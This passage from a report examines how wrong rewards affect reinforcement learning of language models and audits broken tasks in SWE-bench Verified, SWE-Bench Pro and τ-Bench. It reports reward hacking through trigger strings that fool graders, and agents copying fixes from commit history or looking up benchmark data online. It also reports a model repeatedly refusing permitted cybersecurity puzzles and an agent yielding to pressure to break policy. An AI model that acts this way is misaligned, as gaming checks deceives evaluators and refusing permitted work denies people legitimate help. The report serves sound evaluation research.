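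The choice of model matters at least as much. When Lv and colleagues reversed 40% of the rewards, J was 0.2, which would predict learning at about a fifth of the normal speed, but Qwen improved much faster than that. In a second experiment, they ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "First I need to". The model still peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500, before its responses grew so long that they ran out of space. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on grading the answers correctly. The researchers conclude that the model had already learned to reason before this training.

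Llama 3.1 8B was much less tolerant of reversed rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, even though J was 0.4. They also describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math 7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), gains from noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 do not carry over to Llama or OLMo models.

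One explanation for the gains is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math 7B reproduced the rest for 54.60% of them, compared with 3.80% for Llama 3.1 8B. Other researchers attribute the gains to clipping, which can amplify habits a model already has, or to the strength of the model. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

The same issue affects the evidence for lasting damage. When all of the stored answers are wrong, the grader rejects every right answer, so J can't be positive and accuracy should fall. But the policies that Zhu and Kang trained on such labels improved, though by less than they would have with correct labels. Their loss of 9.8 points probably understates the harm wrong labels would do to a model that depended on the rewards to learn something new.

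Differences in training set-up explain some of the remaining difference in results. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a drift penalty and without clipping. With a fixed training length, a model that learns more slowly finishes with lower accuracy, and the drift penalty lowers the accuracy at which the model levels off. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the accuracy of the model trained on noisy rewards by about 6 points. Lv and colleagues used no drift penalty and reported peak scores, which can hide a later decline.

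Together, these differences account for most of the conflict, but nobody has varied them all in one experiment. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that trained a policy, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. High tolerance of wrong rewards may therefore be partly a property of Qwen models.

### What repairing the rewards gains

Xu and colleagues measured the benefit of repairing a real checker. When a small AI judge corrected cases where the checker had rejected right answers during training, the policy scored 54.46, compared with 51.82 without the corrections. It also learned faster at first. The gain of 2.6 points is worthwhile for little extra computation, but modest given how many right answers the checker had been rejecting.

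Other improvements to answer checkers have brought similar or smaller gains. Gupta and Joshi cite a case where combining a rule-based checker with a model added 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. Another checker, xVerify, classified answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but using it as the reward added only 0.8 points.

If the error rates are known, developers can adjust the training instead of the grader. Cai and colleagues describe one method that applies Rogan and Gladen's correction for pass rates to each reward. It replaces the reward r with (r − g)/J, where g is the false-pass rate and J is 1 minus the sum of the false-pass and false-fail rates. With a false-pass rate of 15% and a false-fail rate of 10%, a pass counts as 1.13 and a fail as −0.20. On average, a right response then earns 1 and a wrong one 0, as with a perfect grader.

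Developers have to apply this correction after GRPO calculates the advantages. If they change the rewards first, GRPO cancels the correction when it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. In the group with the false pass, A, B and C would still get +1.29 and the others −0.77. Egashira and colleagues regard the correction as effectively a change in the training step size.

A second method needs only the false-fail rate f, which developers can estimate by sending a sample of rejected responses to an AI judge. It gives accepted responses a weight of f and rejected responses a weight of f − 1, or +0.1 and −0.9 when f is 10%. The weights average zero for right responses and −0.75 for wrong ones, so the policy learns by moving away from wrong responses. Gupta and Joshi report that this method raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the planted false fails depended on format.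 With real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Both methods assume random errors, so systematic errors can make them fail. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the second method failed on wrong stored answers even when given the true error rates, and only rechecking the labels helped.

Egashira and colleagues tried to counter exploitable false passes by using the correct grader for some of the training steps. Using it once every 10 steps was enough to restore most of the accuracy lost to near misses or "Certainly", but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it every second step. In most cases the policies kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed it.

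Repairing the judge can also prevent a collapse. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers searched for short strings that made an AI judge accept wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject them. The average number of false passes during policy training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight runs that had previously collapsed did so again. A new search still found strings that fooled the repaired judge 8.75% to 31% of the time.

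When most errors come from a few tasks, fixing them can take little work. Zhang used 16 sampled programs per exercise to predict which test suites would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the predicted false passes.

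## Broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Developers compare coding models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, two of the most widely used, take their tasks and tests from the history of real software projects. OpenAI audited both in 2026 and afterward recommended neither.

### How a past code change becomes a task

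Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a public website where users report problems as "issues". A programmer who fixes one submits a pull request, which contains the changed code and often new tests. The project's maintainers then decide whether to merge it into the main code.

SWE-bench (2023) turned such fixes from 12 Python projects into tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. A model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A program then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed on the old code and passed after the original fix, so it checks that the problem is gone. The second group passed both before and after the fix, so it checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else.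 The model can't see the tests, and its patch has to pass them all.

Programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can be too strict for other fixes. One task comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, whose diagram generator ignored the type information that programmers add to their code. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, but that name does not appear in the issue. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name therefore fails before the tests check its behavior.

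Tests can also check too little. Another task concerns Django, a framework for building websites, which had two username validators that wrongly accepted a name ending in a line break. If the hidden tests tried only one of them, a patch that fixed only that one would pass. More generally, Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original programmer changed, so a patch can break a distant part of the project and still pass.

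The first version of SWE-bench had many faulty tasks. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented a cleaner subset of 500 tasks, drawn from 1,699 that were each reviewed independently by three experts.

### The tasks that o3 often failed

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the faults they reported.

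| Finding | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand implementation details that the description doesn't give | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any of these faults | 59.4% | 82 |

The Pylint task belongs in the first row. An example for the second row comes from SymPy, an algebra program, where one pull request fixed three issues with the same function. The tests cover all three issues, but the task description includes only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

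The 82 faulty tasks mean that at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. OpenAI chose the 138 audited tasks for their failures, so the 59.4% fault rate among them can't be applied to the other 362. The rate for the whole benchmark is almost certainly below 59.4%, or 297 tasks, because o3 solved the other 362 consistently and couldn't have done so if their tests rejected most correct patches. It would be as low as 16.4% only if all 362 were sound, and most tasks whose tests accept incomplete patches would be among them, because models pass such tasks easily. OpenAI could have estimated the overall rate by also auditing a random sample of the 362 and weighting the result by their share of the benchmark.

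An earlier review, published by Brand and Denain in June 2025, found fewer faults. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading leaderboard entries had solved, judged 14 (35%) invalid, and estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty. If the true rate among such tasks were 59%, a sample of 40 would very rarely contain as few as 14 invalid tasks. One would also expect more faults among tasks that none of the entries solved than among tasks that one model solved unreliably. OpenAI's larger team may have found faults that Brand and Denain missed, or the two teams may have used different standards for invalidity, although Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict to get an upper bound.

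Some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to what their tests check. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers. Some of their tests need network access, for example. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Leaving out tasks can change a score as much as several months of progress would. A model that solves 358 of 477 tasks scores 75%, but if it would have failed the other 23, it would score below 72% on all 500.

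### Passing tasks that should be almost impossible

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for, so the pass rate should be near zero. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had perhaps added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that hidden tests would check the new behavior. The model had evidently learned about the later version of Django in training.

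To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task in the benchmark, across 15 turns per task, while an AI judge rated how much they revealed. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. When GPT-5 gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the identifier of the username task, Gemini reproduced the corrected line of code.

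A model that remembers the original fix can pass a broken task, which makes broken tasks harder to find by looking for a pass rate of 0%. When the tests accept little besides the original fix, a model that remembers it will also score higher than one that solves the problem in its own way. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the same questioning of models turned up fewer and milder cases of memorization and never produced a complete original fix.

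### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale designed SWE-Bench Pro to be harder and less exposed to memorization. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's official page, the 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects, and the original fixes change 107 lines of code on average. Scale's experts kept vague issues but rewrote them and added a list of requirements to each. *SWE-Bench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, states that a professional engineer reviewed every task, removed ambiguous tests and confirmed that the task was solvable.

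OpenAI nevertheless concluded in July 2026 that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that examined each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts at it. The filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews.

For one review, OpenAI used AI agents built on Codex. The agents worked in a copy of each project, where they could run the tests and check whether conventions in nearby code settled an apparent ambiguity. After the agents made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. For the other review, five experienced engineers judged each task, forming an opinion from the description, the tests and the original fix before using the filter's analysis.

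| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the 286 flagged tasks | 70% | 87% |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of all 731 tasks where the main fault was tests that check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The other faults were overly strict tests, descriptions that omitted something the tests required, and misleading descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project. The description specified a single space, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the description would fail.

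The reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little. The agents and the researcher judged this to be the main fault in about 30 tasks, while the engineers judged it to be the main fault in about 69. These faults may be harder to find in the records of attempts. An auditor can spot an overly strict test by finding a good patch that it rejected, but a successful attempt contains no sign that a test is missing, so the auditor has to think of an incomplete patch that would pass. Auditors could check for missing tests more directly by submitting patches with deliberate omissions.

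OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks both the engineers and the agent review found broken. Since both covered the same 286 tasks, the number must be between 163 and 200. They agreed on the kind of fault in 74% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure agreement on whether a task was broken.

The 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag are a bigger gap, because neither review covered them and both percentages count them as sound. If 10% of them were broken, the total would rise to between 33% and 40%. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks and knew it, which may have made them more inclined to find fault. Mixing in some unflagged tasks without identifying them would have tested both the filter and the engineers. The estimate also excludes the 1,134 tasks that Scale keeps private or holds back.

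### More passes than there are sound tasks

The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but not all of the rise came from better models. GPT-5 first scored 23.3%, and Scale Labs' leaderboard now lists it at 41.8%. The leaderboard combines runs limited to 50 turns with runs that had 250 turns and no cost limit, which may explain much of the difference.

A score of 80.3% is also higher than a model could reach by solving only sound tasks. It corresponds to 587 passes out of 731. If 30% of the tasks (219) are broken, only 512 are sound, so even a model that solved all of those must have passed 75 broken ones as well. The minimum depends on which count of broken tasks is right:

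| Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Fewest possible passes on broken tasks | Passes on broken tasks if the model solves 90% of the sound ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 531 | 56 (28%) | 109 (55%) |
| 219 | 512 | 75 (34%) | 126 (58%) |
| 249 | 482 | 105 (42%) | 153 (61%) |

A model can therefore pass some "broken" tasks and score above 70%. Tests that check too little explain some of these passes, since they accept incomplete work. But even if the model passed every task whose main fault was such tests, at least 26 of its passes would be on broken tasks with other main faults by the agent review's count, and at least 36 by the engineers' count.

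A strict test still accepts some correct patches, so a model may pass by choosing the same name or format as the original programmer. It may also have memorized the fix or found it, for example in the project's commit history, the stored record of past changes. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from that history. The reviewers may also have been wrong about some tasks. Separate pass rates for each kind of fault would help distinguish these explanations.

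Replacing SWE-Bench Pro with a benchmark called DeepSWE changed the ranking in Artificial Analysis's index. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests. After the replacement, Codex's index score rose from 65 to 76, putting it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so faulty tests in SWE-Bench Pro may not be the reason for the rise.

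### Replacing a benchmark or repairing it

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch. It argued that the tests in a pull request check one specific change and don't define what any good solution must do. If that is right, benchmarks built from past changes will keep having this problem, however carefully the changes are selected.

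Scale Labs announced SWE-Bench Pro V2 on September 22, 2026. It acknowledged that benchmarks built on GitHub issues have "real limitations", but saw this as a reason "to keep iterating on SWE Bench Pro rather than retire it". It described the new leaderboard as cleaner and harder to game.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues for the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

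The second score, which leaves out the 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty, could be very informative. A model that scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified passed about 404 of its 500 tasks. Its score on the 418 tasks that remain could therefore be anywhere from 77%, if it passed all 82 faulty tasks, to 97%, if it failed them all. The second score would probably still be somewhat too high, because an audit that starts from failures leaves most of the overly lenient tests in place.

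### Patches that pass but aren't ready to merge

Finding out how good the accepted patches are requires reviewing them, as METR did in a small study described in its *Research Update* from August 2025. METR took 18 issues that had taken human maintainers of two large open-source projects between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR then reviewed 15 patches by hand and found that the project couldn't have merged any of them without substantial extra work.

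| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other weaknesses in the code | 64% | 50% |

Only one of the four passing patches failed to do what the issue asked. The other three did, but they lacked tests, documentation or tidy code, none of which the hidden tests measure. These three are false passes if the score is meant to show that a maintainer could use the code as it stands, but not if it is meant to show only that the code works. METR estimated that the four patches needed an average of 26 minutes of further work, about a third of the average time a person had taken to resolve an issue.

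Four patches are too few to establish a rate. If half of all passing patches were ready to merge, a sample of four would contain none that were ready about one time in 16. The two projects also have unusually high standards, and METR's own staff reviewed the patches.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger study with better controls. Four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so a rejection is weak evidence that a particular patch is bad.

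To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34%, for example, becomes 50%. On average, the benchmark's pass rates were 35 points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates before the adjustment and 24 points higher after it. METR concludes that the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass.

Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers wrongly reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one. If they also accepted 10% of the patches they should have rejected, the model with an acceptance rate of 34% would have a true rate of 41% instead of 50%. The 68% comes from 47 patches, so it is uncertain by about 13 points either way, and METR's error bars leave that uncertainty out. The gap is large enough that neither problem is likely to remove it.

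Maintainers rejected some patches for not fixing the issue or for breaking other code, and others only for poor style. The reasons varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers accepted barely rose. The main change was that many tasks went from failing the tests to passing them with poorly written code. A developer who watched only the pass rate would have overestimated how much more useful the newer model was.

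METR found weaker evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate was also rising more slowly than the pass rate. The difference was 9.6 points a year, but it shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that were the best available at release.

The study doesn't show that models can't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

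The 31 patches that had failed the tests covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one of those tasks. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that 59% of often-failed tasks had serious faults, because OpenAI checked whether a task would treat correct solutions unfairly, while METR checked whether the tests had actually rejected a patch worth merging. Maintainers also reject many working patches for their style.

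Even so, one task is fewer than the audit would suggest. If the tests had unfairly rejected a working patch in 59% of the 27 tasks, and maintainers accepted 40% of working patches, they would have accepted patches for about six tasks. Many patches that fail a flawed task probably have real faults too, so removing the unfair tests may raise scores by less than the number of flawed tasks implies. METR's sample is small, though, and it didn't include projects such as Django and SymPy, which supply much of the benchmark.

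### Reading the whole attempt

An agent's transcript shows how it arrived at its result, which the tests and the finished patch don't. The transcript is a log of the agent's instructions, messages and actions, and of what its software tools returned. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, explains why it has begun to study transcripts as well as pass rates. An agent may fail because it can't do the task, but also because it refuses, misuses a tool or runs into a bug.

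UK AISI's case study covered nine models that each attempted 71 cybersecurity puzzles ten times, for a total of 6,390 transcripts. To solve a puzzle, an agent has to find and submit a hidden string of text. The researchers first read failed attempts at ten of the puzzles and noticed that some models refused to take part. They then measured how common refusals were across all the transcripts.

Transcript lengths revealed that one model was repeatedly refusing tasks. About 30% of its transcripts ran to around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually entered its refusal in the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate counted these attempts as failures, so it didn't distinguish refusal from inability to solve the task.

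How much refusals distort a score depends on whether they are spread randomly across attempts or concentrated on particular puzzles. The institute counted a puzzle as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. If refusals affected 30% of attempts at random, they would almost never affect all ten attempts at a puzzle. If they affected every attempt at the same puzzles, those puzzles would look too hard for the model. The second pattern seems more likely, because the refusing model hardly used its main programming tools on seven of the ten unsolved puzzles that the researchers plotted. A pass rate of 0% can therefore result from refusals as well as from a broken task or a lack of ability.

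Several other models worked for a while, then gave up and asked for help or declared the puzzle unsolvable. One wrote a farewell that began "My dearest friend". The researchers caution that they had no fixed protocol for reading transcripts. They also used a language model to label messages in some transcripts and took its labels as accurate.

Kirgis and colleagues used transcripts to look for broken tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They first searched for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that more capable agents failed relatively often. Language models then read the transcripts and stored answers, without seeing the original verdicts, and judged whether each attempt deserved to pass. Finally, the researchers checked every task by hand.

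They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the stored answer conflicted with the airline's policy; in eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous; and in eight, the database or the grading contained an error. They scored each agent by the share of tasks it would pass five times in a row. When they removed the faulty tasks, the average score across 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

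These averages imply a score of only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Removing any 25 tasks with such a low score would nearly double the average, whether or not they were faulty. The evidence that the tasks are faulty therefore comes from the manual check, while the doubling shows only how much the faults lower the average. On SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, the best model must have passed more than a quarter of the broken tasks, although passing five times in a row is much harder than passing once.

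Transcripts can also show that a pass was undeserved. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that read later versions of a project's code, returned prewritten answers or looked up the benchmark's data online. In METR's first study, several attempts passed because the agent had found the original programmer's solution on GitHub, and METR excluded them. The patch alone might not have revealed this, since a copied solution looks like a good one. Kirgis and colleagues advise counting such shortcuts separately in passed and failed attempts before treating them as a cause of inflated scores, because a shortcut that ends in failure doesn't raise the score.

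Two agents with similar scores can also behave very differently. On 13 of the sound airline tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, for example by granting a refund the policy didn't allow.

These analyses often rely on AI judges, which make systematic errors of their own. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behavior in a transcript is easier than completing the task. They still recommend comparing the judge's labels with human readers' labels, on transcripts that weren't used to write the judge's instructions.
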